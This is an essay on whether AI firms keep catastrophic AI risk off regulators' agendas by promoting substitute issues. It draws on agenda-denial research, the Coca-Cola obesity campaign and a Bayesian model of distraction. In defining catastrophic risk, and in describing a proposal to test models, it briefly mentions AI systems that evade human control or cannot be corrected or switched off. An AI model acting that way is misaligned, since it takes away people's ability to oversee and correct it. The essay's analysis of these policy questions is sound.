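# How firms may keep catastrophic AI risk off regulatory agendas by offering substitute issues

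## What it means to keep an issue off the agenda

Issue substitution is a lobbying tactic in which a firm that faces costly regulation promotes a different issue, one that would cost it less, so that legislators and regulators spend their time on that issue instead. The firm can do this without disputing anything its critics say.

Coca-Cola tried this with obesity. By 2014 some public health advocates wanted governments to tax or ban unhealthy foods. In July of that year the company's chief health and science officer, Rhona Appelbaum, emailed a few academics a proposal for a new scientific organisation, the Global Energy Balance Network. The network would teach journalists, doctors and policymakers that obesity comes from an imbalance between the calories people take in and the calories they burn, which would allow more exercise to be offered as a substitute for less soda. *Science organisations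 and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analysed the proposal after a campaign group obtained it through a freedom of information request. Coca-Cola's staff wrote that they wanted to "change the conversation". They advised the network to "play offence with alternative solutions" rather than attack the advocates of taxes directly or defend the status quo. The company spent $1.5 million on the network. When the Associated Press asked about the company's emails in November 2015, Coca-Cola's chief executive conceded, in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2015), that the company had not been transparent enough about its involvement, which was not an admission about its motive. The network collapsed after The New York Times and the Associated Press exposed it, according to EHN's *Coca-Cola's "war" with the public health community*.

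Some people who worry about advanced AI think the AI industry is doing something similar. Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, made the accusation in an interview for The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024). He compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which he said held off regulation for decades by distracting people from lung cancer. He pointed to a change in the international AI summits. The first, in Britain in 2023, grew out of alarm about extinction. At the second, in Seoul, only one of three high-level groups dealt with safety directly, and it covered risks ranging from privacy breaches and job losses to catastrophe. Lobbying could have caused that shift, but so could the differing concerns of the governments involved. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential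 risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* and other critiques make the reverse accusation, that AI firms talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from harm they already cause.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, or that humans lose control of it. The usual examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, an AI-run attack on a power grid, and a system that its developers can no longer correct or switch off. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets the threshold at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Such a threshold suits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control, which might go on for some time before anyone was hurt.

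Present harms are the harms AI already causes, or that people say it causes: discrimination, fraud, harm to children, lost jobs. In one analysis, a California Assembly committee contrasted the "concrete, common" risks of automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with the risks of frontier models, which it called speculative and remote for the moment but potentially catastrophic. At the time, the best models could do certain research tasks at the level of a graduate student. Calling the risks of frontier models remote has since become harder to defend. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from two AI developers.

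### Two kinds of agenda

Keeping an issue "off the agenda" can mean that nobody talks about it or that nobody with power is working on it. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) gave political scientists terms for this distinction. The systemic agenda is the general set of controversies that people accept as legitimate matters of public concern. The institutional agenda is the list of concrete items, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket, that a particular body has scheduled for "active and serious consideration". The institutional agenda is the one that matters for regulation, so "agenda" from here on means the issues that a legislature or regulator is actively considering.

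An issue can be prominent in public discussion but absent from the agenda. Cobb and Elder expected institutions always to lag somewhat behind public discussion, partly because decision makers have limited time and attention. Unfinished and recurring business, such as changes to Social Security, takes up much of both, leaving little room for new issues. Substitution depends on this scarcity, because a firm would gain little by bringing a legislature a second problem if the legislature could consider everything at once.

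Political scientists use the term "agenda denial" for the process by which opponents keep an issue from getting serious consideration. *Analyzing the Net Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial* stresses that opponents can attempt this at any stage of policymaking. The AI case needs this broader definition because catastrophic risk was plainly before the US Congress by December 2026, with Hashim and colleagues counting three serious bills on the most advanced models. Anyone who accuses firms of agenda denial therefore has to explain how legislation is delayed and weakened, as well as why the risk goes undiscussed.

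Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Most provisions in the strongest of the three December bills would not take effect for 18 months. But most bills in Congress move slowly or die, whoever lobbies against them, so delay alone does not show that anyone is to blame.

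### Substitute issues, substitute remedies and open opposition

A target issue is one that a firm wants to keep off regulators' agenda. A substitute issue is one that the firm promotes to take its place. For Coca-Cola, the target issue was the harm done by sugary drinks and the substitute was lack of exercise. In the accusation against AI firms, the target issue is catastrophic risk and the substitutes are mostly present harms.

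The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provides an AI example. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on the firm's website, Perault (2025) told lawmakers not to regulate the building of models and instead to pursue people who use AI to commit fraud, violate civil rights or share intimate images without consent. Perault pointed out that existing law already forbids most of this, so governments might need money, technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. Such a programme would be paid for by wrongdoers and taxpayers and would cost the companies that train models very little, as one would expect of a substitute issue.

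But Perault gives a different reason. He argues that rules on model development would entrench the largest firms, because they can put dozens of lawyers onto compliance and startups can't. This is an ordinary belief for an investor in startups. A later nine-point agenda from a16z, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, fits the accusation even less well. It puts harmful uses first, children second, and catastrophic cyber and national security risks third. Under the third point, it proposes that a federal office test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and for their ability to evade human control. A firm trying to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda would have little reason to list it there. The firm might still prefer a mild response, and testing by a standards office is milder than a power to block a model's release.

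A substitute remedy is a weaker answer to the same issue, promoted in place of a stronger one. For example, Munis (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on who should pay if AI causes a disaster. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the bill OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Fortune that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection. OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have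 the technology. Neither side in this dispute replaced catastrophic risk with another issue, since the bill itself is about catastrophic harm.

Substitute issues are easy to confuse with substitute remedies. If the target issue in Coca-Cola's campaign is obesity, exercise is a substitute remedy that suits the company, but it is a substitute issue if the target is the effect of sugary drinks on people. A rough test is whether the firm's preferred measure would reduce the harm in the target issue if the government fully adopted it. Convicting every fraudster who uses AI would leave the danger of an AI-designed pathogen about the same, so AI fraud is a substitute issue. Requiring developers to publish their safety protocols would reduce that danger, though perhaps only slightly, so it is a substitute remedy.

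Open opposition means arguing directly that the target issue is unreal or that regulating it would do too much harm. The press report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that also included the chipmaker Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. According to the report, the campaign made both arguments, claiming that AI is less an existential danger than a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

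The argument that safety rules would lose the AI race to China is open opposition to those rules, though people often describe it as a distraction. A legislator who wants to respond to it has to consider whether the rules' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, so safety is still being discussed. The argument would become a substitute issue only if firms used it to fill the agenda with other business, such as export policy, so that committees never got to safety. If researchers counted every mention of China as distraction, they would find distraction almost anywhere there was lobbying.

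The same person can openly oppose regulation and offer a substitute issue within a minute. In an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz's representative first said that regulating model development would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, which is open opposition. The representative then said that policy should protect consumers by addressing harmful uses of AI, which is a candidate substitute issue. These labels therefore belong on particular statements, because sorting whole firms into "distracters" and "opponents" would lose most of the information.

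### Which firms

Tegmark's "big tech" covers companies with different interests. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would bear the direct cost of most rules on catastrophic risk, and two of them took opposite sides on the Illinois bills. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz care about the startups they fund. Chipmakers have other concerns. Nvidia's chief executive spent the first days of December 2026 answering hostile questions in Congress about chips diverted to China.

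Trade associations can ask for things that a member does not ask for under its own name. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards were in place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared submissions and found that Anthropic and Microsoft did not mention preemption, a federal override of state laws, in their own. The submissions alone don't show whether this reflects a real disagreement between the association and its members or a convenient division of labour.

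The split extends to election money. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million in donations to Leading the Future from OpenAI's president and his wife, Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's founders. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes AI rules that it thinks constrain innovation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Leading the Future's rival, Public First Action, which wants safety rules. Advertisements from both networks often leave out AI and focus on a candidate's loyalty or hostility to Donald Trump. These advertisements are meant to influence which legislators are elected. They may distract voters from AI, but they don't give regulators a substitute issue to work on.

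### Three claims that need different evidence

The accusation that AI firms distract governments from catastrophic risk bundles together three claims:

1. Firms promote other issues.
2. They do so in order to displace catastrophic risk, displacement being a fall in attention to one issue that a rise in attention to another has caused.
3. The displacement works.

Public material can settle the first claim. Firms publish policy agendas, file submissions, give interviews and buy advertisements, and Perault's essay shows that at least one important investor has urged lawmakers towards present harms and away from model development. The essay can't establish the second claim, which is about purpose. The best evidence of purpose is what people in a firm wrote to each other when they did not expect outsiders to read it or, failing that, behaviour that would be hard to explain any other way. The third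 claim is about legislators and regulators. Testing it requires a measure of what they paid attention to and a believable account of what they would have done if the firms had kept quiet.

Coca-Cola's proposal is unusually good evidence for the first two claims, but almost none for the third. It records what the company hoped for, but doesn't show whether any government dropped a soda tax because of the network, which fell apart under press scrutiny. Tegmark instead inferred a cause from an apparent effect. He had predicted that lobbying would shift attention at the summits, and when attention shifted, he concluded that lobbying was the reason. Without evidence about the lobbying's purpose or what the summits would otherwise have discussed, his conclusion is a hypothesis supported by one observation.

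A firm's intent may also differ from its effect on the agenda. A firm that sincerely cares about fraud may crowd out catastrophic risk without meaning to, while one that schemes to crowd it out may fail, or even help its opponents, because attention to one AI problem sometimes carries over to another. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* makes a case for such carry-over, although Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, warns there that separate laws for separate risks could pull companies in different directions and leave gaps. If attention to child safety does carry over, a developer that promoted it as a substitute issue could increase oversight of its own most capable models.

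## Political science on how issues are blocked and how attention is shared

The theory behind issue substitution dates from the mid-twentieth century, when American political scientists were arguing about who held power in their country. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, Schattschneider (1960) pictured politics as a circle divided by a line into two camps. The dispute between the camps determines who can win and what they would win. Anyone who moves the line to a different angle creates two new camps with a different dispute, which divides some old allies and puts some old enemies on the same side.

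Two lines of conflict can't both dominate at once. To win a big fight, each camp has to unite people who disagree about other issues, so it has to play those issues down. Schattschneider concluded that conflicts compete, and that people who are losing the present fight have a good reason to start a different one. He called this a flank attack and thought it more dangerous than a frontal attack. One of his examples was the Populist movement of the 1890s, which brought together radical farmers from the American West and South. Its opponents revived the old hostility between the regions, which divided the movement's western and southern branches. Conservatives prevailed in both the North and the South without having to win any argument about farming.

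In a speech published as *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), Schattschneider remarked that intelligent people avoid tests of strength on serious matters unless they are sure to win. This helps explain why offering a substitute issue would appeal to a firm facing costly regulation.

But his theory also implies that the tactic has limits. More intense conflicts push out less intense ones, and although people try to create new issues all the time, they nearly always fail. A firm therefore can't expect to divert a legislature from a frightening problem with a dull one. Its best choice is a problem that many people already care about, often for good reasons. This makes substitution hard to recognise, because the ideal substitute issue looks like a worthy cause and may well be one.

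Schattschneider didn't test any of this. He told his audience in 1957 that he was offering a way of looking at politics that nobody could prove. His reasoning was also mostly about parties and majorities. But a legislative committee can hold hearings on fraud and on biological weapons in the same month without anybody changing sides, so substitution in a committee has to work mainly through a shortage of time and attention, which Schattschneider mentioned but did not measure.

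### Decisions that nobody takes

An issue can also disappear without a rival taking its place. Schattschneider wrote that one way to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it. If no public body has the power to act on a complaint, the people who hold it have nowhere to take it. In his words, "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this remark into a theory of power.

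They were responding to Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?*, a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl looked at decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted people as influential if they successfully initiated proposals. Different people were influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

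Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method only covers proposals that somebody made. They argued that power has a second face, which is confining decisions to matters that don't threaten the powerful. People who use power this way work to sustain the values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public view. When they succeed completely, researchers have no decision to examine.

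Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from Dahl's own evidence. New Haven's citizens' commission on redevelopment never vetoed a proposal from the mayor, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike, which would explain the lack of vetoes equally well. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill at estimating what the commission would accept.

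*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named the practice "nondecision-making" and tightened the pair's definition of power. Under this definition, A has power over B when the two want different things and B gives way for fear of losing something that B values more. If a legislator drops a pollution bill because a company might close its local plant, the company has power over the legislator. If the legislator never reaches the bill because hearings on another problem have filled the calendar, this isn't power in the 1963 sense, because nobody has threatened anything. It is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz called manipulation, in which the subject has no real choice about what to do.

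Researchers will find it harder to detect diverted attention than fear of a company, because a legislator who was afraid can say so later, perhaps after retiring. One whose attention went elsewhere may have nothing to admit, and may sincerely believe that the other problem was more urgent.

Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power in 1974. He argued that the powerful can shape what other people want, so that the people who are harmed never form a grievance and there is nothing to keep off the agenda. Substitution requires less, because it can work even on people who know and worry about the target issue, provided they spend their working hours on something else.

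### Dirty air in two steel towns

Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who had both worked with Dahl, thought research on nondecisions was close to hopeless. Researchers can't observe a decision that nobody took. Polsby pointed out that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any city, and asked how anyone could tell which matter. If researchers choose for themselves, they may find only that a city has different priorities from their own. Wolfinger added that people stay out of politics for many reasons, and that a researcher would need a theory of what they would otherwise have done before blaming anyone else for their silence.

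This objection is serious, but decisions that people did take are also hard to study. Domhoff points out in *Who Rules America?* that researchers can seldom say with confidence who won a decision unless they have archives or participants' later revelations, because politicians routinely take credit for things and obscure what happened.

Matthew Crenson tried to answer the objection in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). To avoid guessing what a city should have done about its dirty air, he looked for a similar city that had acted. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, had similar populations and similarly filthy air. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

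Crenson explained Gary's thirteen-year delay mainly by the structure of local industry. East Chicago had several large companies, while U.S. Steel dominated Gary, a town it had founded. Gary also had a strong party organisation. Yet Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done very little to stop an ordinance. When campaigners complained about the smoke, its executives tended to agree that pollution was terrible, and then did nothing. One campaigner regretted that there had never been a fight, because a fight might have got something done. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had been enough to make local politicians anticipate its displeasure and leave the subject alone.

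Because two towns can differ in many ways, Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about pollution. The second pattern suggests that how loudly a lobby opposes things may not be a good measure of its strength.

Comparing Gary with East Chicago answers part of the objection. East Chicago had much the same problem and acted, so action was possible, and Gary's failure to act needs an explanation whatever Crenson thought about clean air. The comparison also narrows Polsby's infinity of non-events to one, Gary's lack of the ordinance that East Chicago had.

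But the comparison doesn't show why Gary waited. Lukes had used Gary as a case of people submitting to something against their interests, repeatedly assuming, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not put the steelworkers out of work. Baldwin thinks this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", because people who want both clean air and work may reasonably put up with smoke. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to treat people as having a single, unified set of interests.

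The objection is stronger for Gary than for East Chicago. A town with one dominant employer has more to lose if that employer leaves than a town with several, so its residents might sensibly be more cautious about regulating smoke even if the company had no political influence. Crenson's theory and a theory about jobs both predict that Gary would act later. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because the company's control over jobs was much of the reason politicians had to fear it. Internal evidence would help, such as a council member's notes explaining why a draft ordinance was shelved.

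More directly relevant to substitution, Crenson also found that city leaders preoccupied with attracting business and industry tended to ignore dirty air. Crenson took this as evidence that issues do not rise and fall independently, and it is what one would expect if economic development were crowding out pollution. But a city that badly needs jobs has reasons both to court industry and to tolerate smoke. The correlation could therefore arise without either issue affecting the other, and without any company having promoted economic development to keep pollution off the agenda.

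### Avoidance, attack and redefinition

By the 1990s political scientists had moved from asking whether opponents can block issues to cataloguing how they do it. In *Cultural strategies of agenda denial*, Cobb and Ross (1997) grouped the methods into avoidance, attack and redefinition.

Avoidance means giving the issue as little recognition as possible. Opponents may ignore a complaint, deny that there is a problem, or postpone a response until people lose interest. U.S. Steel's sympathetic executives are an example. Avoidance takes few resources and leaves campaigners without an opponent. It works best before many people have heard of the issue.

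Attack means discrediting the issue or the people who raise it. After Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book on dangerous car design, General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life. The company's president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law that September. Attack also draws attention to its target, which may be why Coca-Cola's staff advised their obesity network against directly attacking advocates of soda taxes.

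Redefinition means changing what people think the issue is about. For decades before Nader's book, American carmakers and their allies had blamed road deaths on bad driving. The remedy was then to educate drivers and enforce traffic laws, which left the design of cars alone. Nader redefined the same deaths as a failure of engineering. Campaigners redefine issues as much as their opponents do. *Analyzing the Net Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial* interprets opponents' framing of net neutrality as an example of these strategies, and the lack of an agreed definition of the term as a symptom of a battle over framing.

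A substitute issue fits better under avoidance than under redefinition. When the carmakers promoted driver education, they kept road deaths in view and offered another way to reduce them. Better driving would have saved lives, so driver education was a substitute remedy. If they had responded to Nader by campaigning against drunkenness on trains, they would have been offering a substitute issue, without needing to mention cars.

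Substitution, unlike silence, is an active way to avoid an issue. Silence stops working once an issue is well known, because reporters and legislators will ask about it anyway, and attacking the issue keeps it in the news. A firm that talks constantly about another problem can look engaged and public-spirited while saying little about the one it wants to avoid. Substitution is therefore likely to appear mostly after an issue has become prominent and before a legislature has decided what to do about it.

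Cobb and Ross's definition of agenda denial raises Polsby's problem again, because it covers only neglected issues that "one would expect" institutions to take seriously, and that expectation needs a basis. Crenson based his on a comparison with a neighbouring town, and people who accuse a firm of agenda denial need a similar basis for theirs.

### Why attention runs short

Substitution depends on attention being scarce. In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that each public arena where people debate social problems, such as a newspaper, legislature, court or charitable foundation, has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has limited space, a television bulletin limited time, and a committee limited staff hours. Far more situations could count as social problems than these arenas can hold, so the number of recognised problems at any moment depends more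 on the arenas' capacity than on the number of harms in the world.

Hilgartner and Bosk described two levels of competition. In the first, which includes redefinition, rival accounts of the same problem compete to define it, as those blaming drivers and those blaming car design did for road deaths. In the second, which includes substitution, different problems compete for places in the arena. Hilgartner and Bosk also noticed that a problem that does well in one arena tends to spread to others, because journalists watch legislatures and legislators read newspapers. A firm with a promising substitute issue might therefore only need to establish it in one arena.

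Political scientists make a related argument about government institutions. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) starts from the fact that a government can't make policy on something without attending to it, and that its capacity to process information is limited. As a result, institutions underreact to a problem for years and then turn to it abruptly, rather than adjusting smoothly as it gets better or worse. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing.

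Jones and Baumgartner also explain how large institutions get round some of the limits on individuals. A legislature can deal with many issues at once by dividing them among committees by subject. Party leaders and the full chamber can take up far fewer, so issues that need their time must compete for it. A substitute issue might therefore leave the target issue unaffected in committee but block it later.

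Attention can create more policy activity as well as shift it between issues. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of American crime policy in the 1980s. Rising crime brought more media and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which brought more attention. The cycle continued even after the crime rate had stopped rising. A firm that promotes a substitute issue could start a similar cycle, with activity growing far beyond what its modest campaign paid for. That growth might come at the expense of the target issue, or it might come from longer sessions and new staff. The crime example doesn't show which, because it follows one issue and not its competitors.

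Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, made the stronger claim in 1992 that public attention is zero-sum. His theory was that the public has a roughly fixed amount of attention, so one issue can gain only if others lose. Zhu tested this on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, which were competing for Americans' attention in 1990 and 1991. He compared news coverage with opinion polls over time. Earlier studies had usually followed one issue at a time, but Zhu also used coverage of the other two issues to explain concern about each one. The results broadly supported the theory, as attention to one issue tended to draw concern away from the others.

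Zhu's data may be unusually likely to show displacement because they include a war, which is about as intense as an issue can be. Schattschneider would have expected a war to displace a budget deficit, but a company's campaign about a consumer problem is much weaker. Polls can also produce a zero-sum result by design. A common question asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, so someone who switches from "the recession" to "the war" is no longer counted as naming the recession, even if it worries them as much as ever. Experiments can avoid this by measuring concern about each issue separately.

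Public attention also differs from government attention. Wolfe and colleagues complain that media researchers have concentrated on what the public thinks about and rarely traced the effects on policy. They cite a study by Wolfe in which media attention affected how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Zhu's result therefore doesn't show that a committee would drop one issue when voters started worrying about another. To judge that, one would want to know how the committee divides its time and whether it can find more.

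### Ten hearing days

An invented example shows the dependence on capacity. A committee has ten hearing days and divides them among issues in proportion to salience, meaning how much people care about each issue at the time. Salience across all issues adds up to 100 points. The target issue has 30 points, so it gets three of the ten days.

A firm now runs a campaign that adds 50 points to a substitute issue. Concern about the target stays at 30 points, but the total rises to 150. The target's share therefore falls to 20 per cent and its hearings fall from three days to two, even though the firm has not argued against it.

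Suppose instead that the extra interest leads the committee to sit for fifteen days. The target's share is still 20 per cent, which is now three days, the same as before. In general, if the committee has *H* days, the target has *s* points and all issues together have *S* points, then the target gets *H* × *s*/*S* days. When *s* stays the same, the target loses time only if *S* grows by a larger proportion than *H*. In the example *S* grows by half, so the committee needs five extra days to protect the target's time. With only two extra days, the target would get 2.4 days.

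The share of attention is a misleading measure here. The target issue's share falls from 30 to 20 per cent whether the committee sits for ten days or fifteen, but with fifteen days the issue still gets the three days it had before. A researcher who counted the percentage of hearings on each issue would report displacement in both cases. Counting days avoids this mistake.

The target can also keep its time if the campaign for the substitute makes people care more about the target. With the committee still limited to ten days, the target would get its three days back if the firm's 50 points for the substitute also added about 21 points to the target. That is a lot of carry-over, more than two points for every five the firm created, though a smaller amount would still reduce the loss.

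Real committees don't divide their time in strict proportion to each issue's prominence. If Jones and Baumgartner are right that institutions lurch between issues, a committee might give nearly all its days to the most prominent one. Suppose that before the campaign the target had 30 points and no other issue had more than 20. The target would then have had nearly all the committee's days, and the same 50 points for a rival could take nearly all of them away. Displacement would be more severe under this rule than under proportional sharing, though the committee could still protect the target by adding days and reserving them for it.

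Some parts of government can expand their capacity more easily than others. A committee chair can schedule more hearings, a second committee can take up the substitute issue, and an agency can hire staff if it gets the money. Floor time is harder to add. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress without reaching the House floor, which is consistent with a bottleneck there, though party leaders could also have held them back for other reasons. The number of legislators and aides who understand a technical subject well is also fixed in the short run, because training more of them takes longer than adding a hearing. Displacement is most likely where two issues need the same floor time or the same few experts, and least likely where the second issue has its own floor time and experts.

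## A causal model of distraction with true information

A legislator with unlimited time could still be distracted, because evidence for one cause of a problem can be a good reason to doubt another. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) models how this happens. It uses the term "industrial distraction" for a firm's funding and sharing of accurate, and often very good, research that misleads people about what causes a harm.

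Their main example is Coca-Cola, whose Global Energy Balance Network was part of a longer effort. In 2009 the company's chief executive, Muhtar Kent, argued against a proposed soda tax by writing that obesity was "also about calories out", as Groden (2015) recalled in *Coca-Cola responds to criticism over research funding*. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* reports that Steven Blair, an exercise scientist who helped create the network, received about $5.4 million in research funding from the company. The company also helped pick the network's leaders and edited its mission statement, as Choi (2015) reported in *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group*. Yet the internal proposal that Barlow and colleagues analysed called for the network to act as an "honest broker" and to get its scholars nominated to government panels.

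*How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) analysed another set of company emails. The emails show that Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer helped choose the topics that company-funded researchers would present at congresses in 2012 and 2014, although a company memo had denied any such role. In response to the paper, a spokesperson told the BMJ (2020) that "Coca-Cola does not influence the outcomes of any scientific study." That statement could be true and the research could still distract people, because a firm can decide which questions scientists are paid to answer without influencing the results.

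Coca-Cola's campaign didn't share only true information, though. In the network's introductory video, Blair said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity. He later took the video down and retreated from the statement. The first part of O'Connor and Freeborn's model leaves out this kind of denial to isolate the effect of accurate research.

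### How one cause explains away another

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of what depends on what. Each point stands for something that may be true or false, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. A table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. When new evidence arrives, the rules of probability determine how the other beliefs in the network should change. A "rational learner" is someone who follows those rules exactly.

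Someone who starts sneezing should become more confident that they have a cold, and also that the pollen count is high. If they then read that the pollen count is high, they should become less confident that they have a cold, because pollen already accounts for the sneezing. This is called explaining away. Colds and pollen are unrelated, so the pollen count is evidence about the cold only because the person knows they are sneezing.

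In the Coca-Cola version, the learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that sugary drinks cause obesity and 0.4 that sedentary life does. The two claims are independent in the model, so the learner's probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The fourth column below gives O'Connor and Freeborn's probability that obesity would rise under each combination of true and false claims, and the last column multiplies this by the combination's starting probability.

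| Sugary drinks cause obesity | Sedentary life causes obesity | Starting probability | Probability that obesity rises | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.656. When the learner finds out that obesity is rising, the new probability of each combination is its share of that total. Sugary drinks are a cause in the first two rows, so the probability that they are a cause rises to (0.216 + 0.288) / 0.656, or 0.77. Sedentary life is a cause in the first and third rows, so its probability rises to (0.216 + 0.128) / 0.656, or 0.52.

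Now suppose that research funded by the soda company convinces the learner that sedentary life is definitely a cause. Only the first and third rows remain, and their products add up to 0.344. The learner's probability that sugary drinks are a cause falls to 0.216 / 0.344, or 0.63. Nobody has told the learner anything false, but the learner has lost most of the suspicion of soda that the rise in obesity had created. A legislator who would support a soda tax only if this probability were above 0.7 would have supported it before the research but not after.

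O'Connor and Freeborn chose these numbers for illustration, and the effect shrinks if the research is not fully convincing. If the research raised belief in sedentary life from 0.52 to only 0.8, belief in sugary drinks would fall to about 0.69. Explaining away can also vanish if the two causes reinforce each other. If obesity had a 0.1 chance of rising with neither cause, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, certainty about sedentary life would leave belief in sugary drinks unchanged at 0.82.

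A second version of the model keeps the rates of soda drinking, inactivity and obesity fixed, and changes the learner's beliefs about how strongly each cause acts. The learner at first believes that heavy soda drinking without inactivity gives a 0.8 chance of rising obesity. Research then persuades the learner that inactivity has a stronger effect than they had thought. Since the overall probability of rising obesity is fixed, the learner must attribute less of it to something else, and the figure for soda drops to 0.5. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that this result depends on assumptions about which beliefs the research leaves unchanged.

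Real people may not respond as the model predicts. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) report in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people do explain causes away, but usually less than the rules of probability require, which would make distraction weaker than in the model. O'Connor and Freeborn expect repetition to strengthen distraction, since people tend to believe claims they hear often and a company can afford to repeat its claims.

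### Whether the learner is misled

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this learner is misled because the company has selected the evidence, even if inactivity does cause obesity and the learner has responded correctly to that truth. The learner gets a great deal of information about exercise and too little about soda. The company picks causes that the public isn't already thinking about because those will change the most minds.

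In the model, if the learner also saw enough evidence to be certain that sugary drinks cause obesity, belief in that claim would be 1, and no amount of research on exercise could lower it. This kind of distraction therefore works only if the learner is still uncertain about the firm's product. The model's learner doesn't consider the source of the research, but a more suspicious learner could partly protect themselves by asking why a soda company had so much to say about exercise and so little about soda.

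The reply also means that the same study can inform or distract people, depending on what else they have read. O'Connor and Freeborn accept that research on exercise can be important, and that it can be hard to tell whether a given study is propaganda or normal science.

### A vaccine for tooth decay, and wind turbines

In the second form of distraction, a firm promotes something that would supposedly make its product harmless. By 1950 the American sugar industry's research foundation knew that sugar damaged teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) found that the foundation's stated aim in dental research was to control decay by methods other than eating less carbohydrate. Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation helped fund a British laboratory that used monkeys to develop a vaccine against tooth decay, along with an enzyme to break up plaque.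 One idea was to mix the enzyme with sugar and sprinkle it on desserts. Government scientists had already tested a vaccine on hamsters without success, and by 1962 they suggested that controlling decay would take other measures.

In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, the learner starts with a belief of 0.6 that sugar causes tooth decay and 0.1 that an effective vaccine exists. If sugar causes decay, the probability that decay rises is 0.9 without a vaccine and 0.2 with one. If sugar doesn't cause decay, the probability is 0.1 either way. When the learner finds out that decay is rising, their belief that sugar is the cause increases to 0.93. If they then come to believe that an effective vaccine exists, it falls to 0.75, because sugar no longer explains the rise as well.

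The effect is larger when the learner is predicting whether decay will rise. With the same figures, the probability of a rise is 0.54, and belief in the vaccine lowers it to 0.16. This drop would remove most of the reason to restrict sugar.

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that distracting mitigations usually require false claims, because a firm whose product really had become harmless wouldn't need propaganda. They give plastic recycling as an example. They also include technologies that might work one day, such as carbon capture, because they say firms promote them cynically while the benefits are still unclear. But a firm can promote an unproven technology because it honestly expects the technology to work, so the charge of cynicism needs its own evidence.

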